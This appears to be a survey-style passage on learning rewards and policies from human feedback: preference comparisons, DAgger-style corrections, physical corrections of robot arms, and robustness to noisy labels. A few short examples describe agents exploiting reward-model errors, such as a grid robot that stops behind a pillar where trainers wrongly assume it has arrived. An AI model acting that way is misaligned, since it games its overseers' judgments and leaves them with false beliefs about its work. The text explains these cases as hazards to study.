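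A choice between whole clips has to be converted into predicted rewards for single moves. Let f be the predicted reward for a move over clear floor and m the predicted reward for a move into the mark. The first clip totals 2f and the second f + m. Both contain a floor move, which cancels out, so the difference is f − m. Choosing the first clip therefore raises f and lowers m. In a real task, hundreds of overlapping comparisons jointly adjust the predicted rewards, and a neural network generalizes the result to similar states.

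Comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine the overall level of the rewards. Adding 2 to both f and m leaves f − m unchanged, but every floor move would then earn +1, and the grid robot could collect reward forever by wandering. This problem did not arise in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues because the agent could not change the length of an episode. The researchers had removed early endings for a different reason: an episode that stops when a robot falls over already reveals that falling is bad.

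The comparisons can also leave the scale of the rewards undetermined. If the trainer picked the clear floor 99.3% of the time, the best fit would be f − m = 5, but if the trainer picked it every time, a wider gap would always fit better. The researchers limited this growth with regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, and rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the agent used them.

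Some recent methods keep the formula but apply it to the policy. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the summed reward with α log π(τ), where π(τ) is the probability that the policy chooses the actions in sequence τ and α is a positive constant. A label then changes the policy directly. Since 2022, researchers have also questioned whether people judge clips by summed reward.

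### Allowing for mistakes

According to the formula, a person almost never errs when one clip is much better. But people press the wrong key on easy pairs too. An earlier method, *Programming by Feedback* (2014), had already included an estimate of the user's competence. Christiano and colleagues used a fixed allowance, assuming that 10% of answers are random. Half of the random answers go to each clip, so the probability becomes

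P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

For the two grid clips, this allowance lowers the predicted probability of the correct answer from 0.993 to 0.944. Correct answers have almost the same effect as before, but mistaken ones have much less. If the trainer hits the wrong key and records that the clip with the mark is better, the loss from this label is −log 0.056, or about 2.9, instead of −log 0.0067, or about 5.0.

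However large the difference between the clips, the loss from one label can't exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.0. Without the allowance, a mistaken label on clips 20 points apart would add about 20 to the loss, and the model could reduce its total loss by making many good predictions worse to fit that label. In the grid example, the allowance also reduces how hard the wrong label pushes the two sums together, to about a ninth of what it would otherwise be. The 10% figure was an assumption about people rather than a measurement, and later studies tested how much label error such methods can withstand.

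### Choosing which clips to show

Most random pairs of clips add little information, because the reward model can already predict which clip a person will prefer. To find better pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models. They trained each on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so each sample repeated some labels and left out others. They rescaled each model's predictions separately, then averaged them to get the agent's reward.

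The software drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, and each model predicted which clip the person would prefer. The software then sent the person the pairs whose predictions varied most. If the three models give probabilities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 for one pair of grid clips, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for another, the person sees the second pair.

This rule resembles Wilson and colleagues' query by disagreement, with reward models in place of policies. It is crude, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, because the models may disagree about a pair even when the answer would not improve the agent. In some of their tasks, choosing pairs this way gave worse results than choosing at random. They thought estimating the value of each answer, as APRIL does, would be better, but left this to later work.

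### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm gave most of the labels. For each task, they received a short description and an instruction to "select the one in which better things happen". For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. They also had instructions to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what they saw, which is close to asking them to compare the clips' partial returns. They took an average of 3 to 5 seconds per answer, and between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task.

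The researchers ran the same method with a scripted teacher that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, and trained other agents on the true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards, agents trained with 700 labels performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, though they improved less steadily. Human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as scripted ones, depending on the task. With 1,400 scripted labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to true reward.

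On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels worked clearly better than scripted ones. The contractors gave first priority to the robot standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

Atari was harder. The scripted teacher's results varied between the seven games:

| Games | Agents with scripted labels, compared with agents trained on the true score |
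|---|---|
| Pong, BeamRider | Equal or close with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower to learn |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Much improvement, but never equal |
| Enduro | Both had difficulty learning |

Agents trained on 5,500 human labels did about as well as agents trained on 5,500 scripted labels, or slightly worse, and often did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 scripted labels. Contractors made mistakes and disagreed with each other. They also worked at uneven times, which bunched their labels around a few kinds of situation. On Qbert, a game about hopping between coloured blocks, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of this game were too confusing to judge.

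In Enduro, a racing game that awards points for overtaking, an agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could improve in small steps.

Every result with human labels comes from a single run, while the scripted results average three or five runs, so small differences between them mean little. One of the researchers gave the labels for two of the robot tasks because time was short.

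The method also trained behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. The one-legged robot learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and could judge the results only by watching them.

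Reviews differ on how much human effort the approach requires. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) says it drastically reduces human effort, while *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls the results with human labels mixed and the 5,500 labels for Atari a large number. Those labels covered at most 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million that an agent played. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so they saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels much further. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to the method.

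### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and trained new agents to find out which parts mattered. The labels were scripted, so any loss of performance came from the change to the method, not from human error.

Matching the original results on the robot tasks with single frames instead of clips would have taken many more comparisons. The researchers also tried fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward instead of to comparisons. An exact score contains more information than a choice, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, because rewards there vary widely in size and the exact totals are hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

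Collecting all the labels at the beginning produced the strangest failures. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and each scores when the other misses. Some agents trained only on early labels learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They kept returning the ball in the same pattern, in rallies that could go on forever.

### Why feedback has to continue

An untrained Pong agent misses the ball most of the time and rarely wins a point, so early clips provide plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little that scoring is good. The reward model learns to penalize misses and the agent becomes good at returning the ball, but endless rallies receive as much predicted reward as any other behavior the model has learned to evaluate.

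The grid robot can fail in the same way. Early on it wanders near the start, and the trainer compares clips of clear floor with clips of the mark. The reward model learns that the mark is bad, but no clip shows the robot reaching the goal. If the robot maximises the predicted reward, it has no incentive to go there and may pace up and down on the clear floor. If the trainer keeps comparing clips, they will prefer the first one in which the robot happens to reach the goal over one of it pacing, and the model will begin to predict a reward for arriving.

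Training the agent also makes errors in the reward model more harmful. At first, a wrong prediction about an unusual state matters little because the agent rarely visits it. But if the prediction is too high, training pushes the agent towards that state until it spends much of its time there. People label the agent's current behaviour, so the new labels cover the states it has begun to exploit.

Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training, with more at the start. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed clips from an untrained policy. The labeling rate then fell gradually, reaching half its initial level after 2 million steps. For Atari, they collected 500 comparisons before training began. They trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that old clips of poor play could not outweigh new ones.

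A program can follow this schedule easily, but it is awkward for people. Training on an Atari game took about a day. The contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and worked at their own pace. On the hopping task, one contractor departed from the schedule, and the agent's progress became irregular.

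## Corrections as a form of imitation, 2011 to 2022

Demonstrations, like early clips, leave out some of the states the learner later reaches. If the trainer has only driven the grid robot along the right route, the recordings don't show how to get back to that route from elsewhere. From 2011, researchers dealt with this by having a person correct the learner in the states it reached.

### Compounding error

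Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visited. An episode lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. After its first mistake the policy may be in a state that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A mistake at the first step then costs up to T, a mistake at the second up to T − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is therefore at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or roughly εT²/2. Researchers usually quote a simpler and looser bound, which Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010:

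extra cost ≤ T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, and doubling the length of the episode quadruples it. If each mistake lost the agent one step and had no after-effects, the expected extra loss would be only Tε, or 0.1.

A person who corrects the learner as it practises can bring the bound down to the order of Tε, but only under certain assumptions. The error rate ε now has to hold in the states that the policy itself reaches, which is harder to achieve than the same rate on the demonstrator's route. An expert must also be able to recover cheaply from a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The bound becomes

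extra cost ≤ uTε

With u = 1, the bound is 0.1. On a clear grid floor, a step in the wrong direction wastes two moves, so u = 2 and the bound is 0.2. If one wrong step sends the robot down a stairwell, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, which they presented at a conference in 2011, introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

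1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The learner runs its current policy. Optionally, the expert's action replaces the learner's at each step with a probability β, which shrinks from round to round.
3. The expert labels every state visited in that run with the action they would have taken there.
4. The software adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
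5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the researchers keep the policy that does best in a test.

Each round is still ordinary supervised learning and uses no reward. Unlike in cloning, the collection gradually fills with states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies the uTε bound up to a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. If the learner's network or formula is too simple to match the expert in those states, ε stays large however many labels the expert gives.

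The first test of DAgger was a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, where a human supplied the correct steering for each image. Cloning didn't improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. With an earlier interactive method, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

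In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario often got stuck against one with no example of what to do next. DAgger's Mario got stuck in the same places early on, but the expert labeled those situations with the action it would take, and Mario learned to jump free. DAgger's Mario covered about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

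The planner could label any number of states, but a person gets tired and has to supply an action for every step of every run. A kart lap produced about 1,000 labels at five per second, so labelling 20 laps in real time would take over an hour. In the plain version of DAgger, the person's actions also have no effect on what happens next, so someone turning the steering wheel would not see the car turn in response.

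### Letting the person decide when to take over

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that this disconnection makes the labels worse. People steer by watching how the car responds and correcting as they go. If their actions never take effect, they lose this feedback. If control switches back and forth at random, as it does when β is above 0, the car seems to lag and the driver may overcorrect. On a real road, DAgger also lets a half-trained policy drive the car.

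In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The software records labels only during these takeovers, adds them to the original demonstrations and retrains the policy after each round. The person no longer has to label every state, but they must watch constantly and react fast. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unsuitable where nobody can spot danger in time. They also give no bound like DAgger's.

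Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars about every 30 metres. All the policies began with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as the human's share of control shrank. The team suspected that the apparent lag was degrading the labels but did not test this separately.

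Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. In the final test, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's policy stayed on the road and had no collisions. The cloned and DAgger policies drove only about a kilometre each, and Kelly and colleagues said there was too little data to treat the result as more than promising. The comparison also counts labels rather than hours, so it leaves out the time the person spent watching a policy drive well.

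Kelly and colleagues also used the timing of takeovers to set a danger threshold. They trained several copies of the policy and measured uncertainty by the spread of their outputs. They recorded the uncertainty at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get the threshold. In simulation, policies that started in states below the threshold had 12 times fewer collisions per metre than those that started above it.

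### Copying the corrector's mistakes

Both methods copy the person's actions, including the bad ones. DAgger's bound limits how much worse the learner can be than the expert, but gives no reason to expect the learner to do better.

The grid has a five-move and a seven-move route around the marked cell. If the trainer notices only the longer route and corrects the robot onto it, a robot that copies corrections will keep taking seven moves. More corrections of the same kind will only strengthen this behavior.

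Inconsistent corrections can be worse than consistently poor ones. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), lists human inconsistency and mistakes among the main difficulties of teaching this way. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) adds that people act partly from memory, so they may respond differently to the same state. If a driver passes a parked car on the left once and on the right the next time, a policy that minimises its squared error will steer halfway between the two and hit the car.

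The person may also react to something the learner cannot observe. HG-DAgger's driver could see the whole scene, but the policy received only seven numbers, such as the car's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane. If the driver swerved to avoid something those numbers didn't capture, nothing in the policy's input would explain the swerve. Since 2023, robotics researchers have combined takeovers with reinforcement learning, partly so that the robot can outperform its operator.

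### Reading a correction as evidence about the reward

An agent can also learn what a person wants from a correction, without copying the movement. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) considered a robot arm that carries a mug too high above a table. Someone worried about breakage pushes the arm down. Most robots designed to be safe around people give way to the push and then return to the planned height, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues treated the push as a sign that the robot's reward function was wrong.

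In their method, the reward of a path is θ · Φ. The list Φ adds up measurable features along the path, such as height above the table, and θ holds a weight for each feature. The robot knows the features but not the right weights. Whenever a person pushes, it does the following:

1. It bends the rest of its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wanted.
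2. It adjusts the weights by the difference in features between the two paths.
3. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on with the task.

The adjustment in step 2 is

θ ← θ + α(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path))

where α sets the size of the change. If the corrected path is lower than the original, the weight on height falls and the robot keeps the mug low for the rest of the task.

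The rule follows from an assumption about how people push. Bajcsy and colleagues assumed that a person is exponentially more likely to choose a path with a higher reward, less a penalty for the effort of pushing. They also assumed that the right weights are probably close to the starting weights θ₀. After some approximations, the most probable weights are those that maximise

θ · D − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2α)

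where D is the sum of all the feature differences so far and ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the distance from the starting weights. Setting the rate of change to zero gives θ = θ₀ + αD, which is what the rule produces when the robot applies it push by push.

On the grid, the relevant features are the numbers of moves made and marked cells crossed. The robot plans a three-move path through one marked cell, and the trainer corrects it to five moves that avoid the cell. Like a demonstrated detour, the correction shows only that crossing the marked cell is at least as bad as making two extra moves.

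The update rule is cruder than this inference. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of −1 per move and 0 per marked cell, and α is 0.5. The correction adds two moves and removes one marked cell, so the weight on moves rises from −1 to 0 and the weight on marked cells falls from 0 to −0.5. The detour now scores higher than the original route, as the trainer wanted. But extra moves no longer lower a route's score, so the robot has no incentive to reach the goal quickly.

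Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. It is common with robot arms, because a person who pushes an arm downwards usually also tilts it or shifts it sideways. To avoid it, they update only the one feature that the person most probably meant to correct, which depends on picking the right feature. If the grid robot changes only the weight on marked cells, the penalty for each move stays at 1, and it takes five such corrections before the robot prefers the detour.

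A learned reward can also carry over to new situations. Losey and colleagues point out that a robot corrected towards one table will also move closer to a second one. A learned reward can even lead to a better route than the correction. If the trainer corrects the grid robot onto the seven-move route, the robot can infer that entering the marked cell is at least as bad as making four extra moves. A planner with that reward will choose the five-move route, which the trainer overlooked.

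### A user study with a robot arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with 10 people from the Berkeley campus, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup, and its initial reward was wrong in a different way for each task. It tilted the cup in the first task, carried it too high in the second, and passed over a laptop in the third. The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked them to get the robot to follow it with as little pushing as possible. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that gave way to pushes but always returned to its plan. The order of the two robots varied between participants.

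With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot's path was closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three). Participants also rated the robots on a seven-point scale:

| Participants' rating | Robot that returned to its plan | Robot that learned |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
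| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in the last row could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.82). One participant said that after a hard push the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly.

The study shows that learning from pushes is better than ignoring them, but it doesn't show that learning is better than copying, because no robot in the study copied the pushes. The conditions also favoured the method. The robot had to weigh only two features, its speed and the one that was wrong, and the researchers had chosen both. In a home, the person might care about something that none of the robot's features cover. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, found that methods of this kind then fail even if they keep track of their uncertainty, because they compare only the available explanations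 and don't allow for all of them being wrong. For example, a robot with features only for height and speed would have to interpret a push away from the laptop as a preference about height or speed.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, removed the fixed list. They trained one neural network on demonstrations, rankings and corrections, and for corrections it learned to give the person's corrected path a higher reward than slightly altered versions of it. In their user study, participants preferred robots trained this way to ones trained by imitation methods that also combined several kinds of feedback.

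### Does the learner need the interaction?

For more than a decade, the T² bound was the standard argument for correcting a learner while it practises. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenged that argument in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* by showing that cloning can need far fewer demonstrations than the usual analysis implies, although the bound itself is correct for a given ε. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, doubling the length of a task quadruples the number of demonstrations needed under the usual analysis. In their analysis, the number can merely double, which matches the known guarantee for DAgger.

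Their result concerns a policy trained with the logarithmic loss, which is already standard practice. For each recorded action, the loss is −log of the probability that the policy gave to that action. Adding these up over an episode gives −log of the probability that the policy would choose the whole sequence, so the training treats each demonstration as a unit. Let n be the number of demonstrations, R the largest possible total reward and N the number of policies the learner can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward lost compared with the expert is at most

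8R · log(2N/δ) / n

The length T does not appear. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, R is 1 and longer tasks need no more demonstrations. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to T.

The proof uses the fact that the policy and the expert visit the same states until the policy first departs from what the expert would do. The chance that the policy makes a mistake somewhere in its own episode is therefore the same as the chance that it would disagree with the expert somewhere along a demonstration. Demonstrations are enough to estimate that chance, and a mistake can't lower the total reward by more than R. Foster and colleagues bound the chance of any mistake in an episode directly, whereas the older analysis multiplied the average error per step by T to get it.

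They also constructed a problem with two states and two actions in which no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor, even by querying the expert at every step. This holds even though mistakes are easy to recover from. So interaction cannot improve the rate in general, although it can still help in particular problems.

The result requires an expert that always chooses the same action in the same state. If the expert's choices vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², although interaction doesn't remove that growth in general either. The learner must also use the same network at every step, as nearly all practical systems do, and be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make cloning noticeably worse. But the expert there was a neural network with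 the same architecture as the learner, so the learner could, by design, represent the expert's policy exactly.

DAgger's best-known successes probably fall outside these conditions. The kart's controller was a linear formula applied to a 25-by-19-pixel image, which is unlikely to reproduce a human driver exactly. In Mario, the expert could see the game's internal state, which was hidden from the learner. Cloning stopped improving in both games as demonstrations accumulated, whereas under the new bound its loss should keep shrinking. Foster and colleagues leave the case of an imperfect learner largely to future work and expect interaction to help in some practical problems. In an example they call somewhat contrived, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but the damage is easy to repair at the second step. DAgger learns the repair from a few episodes, while cloning needs many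 demonstrations to learn the first action.

Later replies have partly been about what to count. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) accepts that questioning an expert brings no general advantage when there is a single agent, and calls the finding surprising given the earlier theory. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) objects that Foster and colleagues count whole episodes, although a person can label a single state. Its method, STAGGER, needs significantly fewer labelled states than cloning if the expert can recover from mistakes easily. In simulated robot tasks, its total labelling cost was also lower as long as an interactive label was not much more expensive than a recorded one. That condition may be hard to meet with people, because someone demonstrating a task produces a label at every step just by doing it. In July 2026, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* took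 up the same question for imitation methods based on learned values.

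## Wrong and inconsistent labels, 2017 to 2026

The people who compare, rate and correct an agent make mistakes, and they don't all want the same thing. How much this matters depends on where the bad labels come from. On the grid, four different things can go wrong:

- random slips: the trainer presses the wrong key now and then, equally often on every pair of clips
- errors tied to the clip: one marked cell lies in shadow on the video, and trainers usually miss it
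- disagreement: some trainers want the robot to hurry through the mark, while others want it to go round
- exploited errors: a pillar hides the goal from the camera, trainers assume that a robot behind the pillar has arrived, and the robot learns to stop there

### What a slip costs

Suppose a trainer reverses the intended answer with probability e, whatever the clips show. If a trainer who never slipped would choose clip 1 with probability p, the recorded labels favour clip 1 with probability

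p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

The labels still lean the right way, but the lean shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With p = 0.6 and e = 0.3, for example, they favour clip 1 only 54% of the time. The random scatter in an average of n labels shrinks with the square root of n, so detecting the smaller lean takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels:

| Share of answers reversed | Labels needed, compared with no slips |
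|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

When e = 50%, the labels contain no information. The multiples are most accurate for close pairs, where even careful answers vary. Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% of answers being random, which corresponds to e = 5% because half of the random answers are right by chance.

Extra labels help only while most answers are right. Otherwise, they increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer. If 60% of the answers about the shadowed cell are wrong, for example, a majority vote is right about 25% of the time with 11 labels and about 2% of the time with 101.

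An overall error rate doesn't show whether mistakes are concentrated on the shadowed cell or spread evenly. If the shadowed cell appears in a tenth of the pairs and trainers get 4.4% of the other pairs wrong, the overall rate is 10%, the same as for a trainer who mislabels one pair in ten at random. Collecting 1.6 times as many labels makes up for the random mistakes, but correcting those about the shadowed cell takes different evidence, such as labels collected under better lighting or from a trainer who knows that the mark is there.

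### PEBBLE

Labeling mistakes matter more when there are few labels. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) greatly reduced the number an agent needs by changing two parts of the 2017 method.

The policy-gradient algorithms of 2017 learned only from the agent's latest behaviour. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores the agent's past steps and keeps learning from them. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates them all after each update.

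The other change comes before anyone gives a label. An untrained robot twitches at random, which gives a person little to judge. PEBBLE's agent therefore spends its first 10,000 steps exploring, with the reward

r = log ‖s − sₖ‖

where s is the current state and sₖ is the k-th nearest to it among the stored states. The reward is high in unfamiliar states, so the robot learns to move in varied ways, and the first clips show a person something worth comparing.

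PEBBLE learned from 1,400 labels given by a scripted teacher that never made mistakes, and it matched agents trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. With the same number of labels, an updated version of the 2017 method could not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The researchers also gave labels themselves, in sessions of at most an hour. A one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, down from 900 in the 2017 experiment, and a four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200.

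### B-Pref's flawed teachers

A perfect scripted teacher makes a method look better than it would with people. Later in 2021, Lee, Smith and colleagues, in *B-Pref*, published a set of tests with scripted teachers that have one flaw each. All of them follow the same formula. Let G be a clip's total reward with later steps weighted more heavily:

G = Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ

Here H is the number of steps in the clip, and γ discounts earlier steps more than later ones. The teacher chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with βG in place of a clip's predicted total. In the limit of infinite β, the teacher always picks the clip with the higher G, and at β = 0 it chooses at random.

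| Teacher | Flaw | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Often errs on close pairs, rarely on easy ones | β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Reverses a fixed share of its answers | 10% reversed |
| Myopic | Judges mainly by the end of the clip | γ = 0.9 |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips earn too little | Threshold rises with the agent's skill |
| Indifferent | Declares a tie if the totals are close | Threshold rises with the agent's skill |

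With γ = 0.9, the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry just over half the weight. The threshold for skips and ties is a tenth of the current policy's average return over the same number of steps.

The mistaken and stochastic teachers, which give wrong labels, often made results much worse. Skips and ties did little harm, and on a difficult task with a four-legged robot they gave better results than perfect labels. Ties may have helped because a perfect teacher has to name a winner even when two clips are almost equal, and the label doesn't show how small the difference was.

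Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, later tested PEBBLE with most of these teachers and reported the scores:

| Teacher | Walker, a two-legged robot (average return) | Robot arm pressing a button (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 100% |
| Indifferent | 931 | 100% |
| Skipping | 904 | 100% |
| Myopic | 763 | 99.8% |
| 10% reversed | 749 | 93% |
| 30% reversed, with twice the labels | 431 | 22% |

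The four-legged robot's return fell from 620 with a perfect teacher to 125 with 30% of the labels reversed. Three later methods, designed to learn from even fewer labels than PEBBLE, mostly did worse than PEBBLE when errors were common. Cheng and colleagues concluded that trying to use fewer labels had made these methods too dependent on the quality of each label.

### Filtering suspect labels

RIME adds a label filter to PEBBLE. The filter relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A label that contradicts a partly trained reward model is therefore more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with it.

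The filter needs a threshold for how much contradiction to tolerate. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^−ρ (here e is the base of natural logarithms, not the error rate). The opposite answer gets at most 1 − e^−ρ. If someone reverses the label, its loss is therefore at least

−ln(1 − e^−ρ) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

With ρ = 0.1, correct labels have losses of at most 0.1 and reversed labels at least 2.35.

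In practice nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the previous update. It also raises the threshold to allow for new kinds of behaviour, on which even correct labels can have a high loss:

threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + b · s

Here s is the standard deviation of the losses, and b falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter becomes stricter. At each update RIME does the following:

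1. It trains on every label whose loss is below the threshold.
2. If a label's loss is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, it reverses the label and trains on the result. At that point the model gives the recorded answer a probability below 1 in 1,000.
3. It leaves out the labels in between, but keeps them in storage and checks them again next time.

For the two grid clips from earlier, the model gives the clear-floor clip a 99.3% chance of being preferred to the clip with the mark. A label that prefers the mark therefore has a loss of 5.0. With ρ = 0.1, s = 0.5 and b = 1, this is above the threshold of 2.85, so RIME leaves the label out. If the model's probability later rises to 99.95%, the loss rises to 7.6 and RIME reverses the label.

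A filter like this needs a reasonable reward model from the start, because a bad one would reject correct labels and then learn from the rest. RIME therefore trains the reward model during the exploration phase to predict the exploration reward. PEBBLE keeps only the policy from that phase, while RIME also keeps the reward model and the network that estimates action values.

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with other defences when 30% of the labels were wrong:

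| Method | Walker (return) | Four-legged robot (return) | Button (success) | Hammer (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with softened labels | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE, dropping the labels with the largest loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Softening labels, which means recording 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%, barely helped, as B-Pref's tests had also found. It differs from the 2017 allowance, which changes the model's prediction rather than the label. The method that drops labels came close to RIME on two tasks, but the researchers had capped the share it dropped at 30%, the true error rate, which nobody would know when the labels come from real people.

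RIME's parts worked best together. On Walker at 30% error, PEBBLE's return was 431. The early training of the reward model alone raised it to 483, the two thresholds alone raised it to 457, and both together raised it to 741. On a sixth task, a running robot called Cheetah, RIME did no better than PEBBLE on average across error rates from low to high.

Even with a filter, RIME needs more labels when more of them are wrong. With 500 labels on Walker, its return was 909 at 10% error, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels raised the return to 894 at 20% error, close to the 909 at 10%, but only to 741 at 30%. This roughly fits the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, under which 20% error requires 1.8 times as many labels as 10%, and 30% requires four times as many. The scores varied widely between runs, so the agreement may be partly luck.

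Cheng and colleagues also tried human teachers. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, with no other instructions. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

If those contradictions had been random errors, the 100 labels would have been only as useful as about four error-free ones, far too few to teach a backflip. The students probably made most of their mistakes on pairs that looked alike, where a wrong answer does little harm. Some may also have disagreed with the experts about what a good backflip looks like.

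### Errors tied to the clip

B-Pref's mistaken teacher reverses its answers without regard to what the clips show. In January 2026, Li, Kethireddy and Das, in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with teachers whose errors depended on the content of the clips. They compared several kinds of error, always with the same overall share of wrong labels:

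- similar clips: the teacher is more likely to err when the robots' states and actions are close together
- effort: the chance of an error depends on how hard the robots drive their joints in the two clips
- uncertain pairs: the teacher gets every pair wrong for which the reward model predicts nearly equal totals
- mixtures: errors fall mainly on pairs that are both uncertain for the model and either similar or very different in effort

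RIME's average returns on the Cheetah task show how much the type of error matters:

| Where the errors fall | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Effort | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| Uncertain pairs | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Similar and uncertain pairs | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

When a reward model predicts equal totals for a pair, right and wrong labels both have a loss of 0.69. That is far below RIME's threshold in the grid example, so the filter accepts both. The model can learn the most from these pairs, and methods that choose questions by disagreement, as RIME does, select them for the teacher to label.

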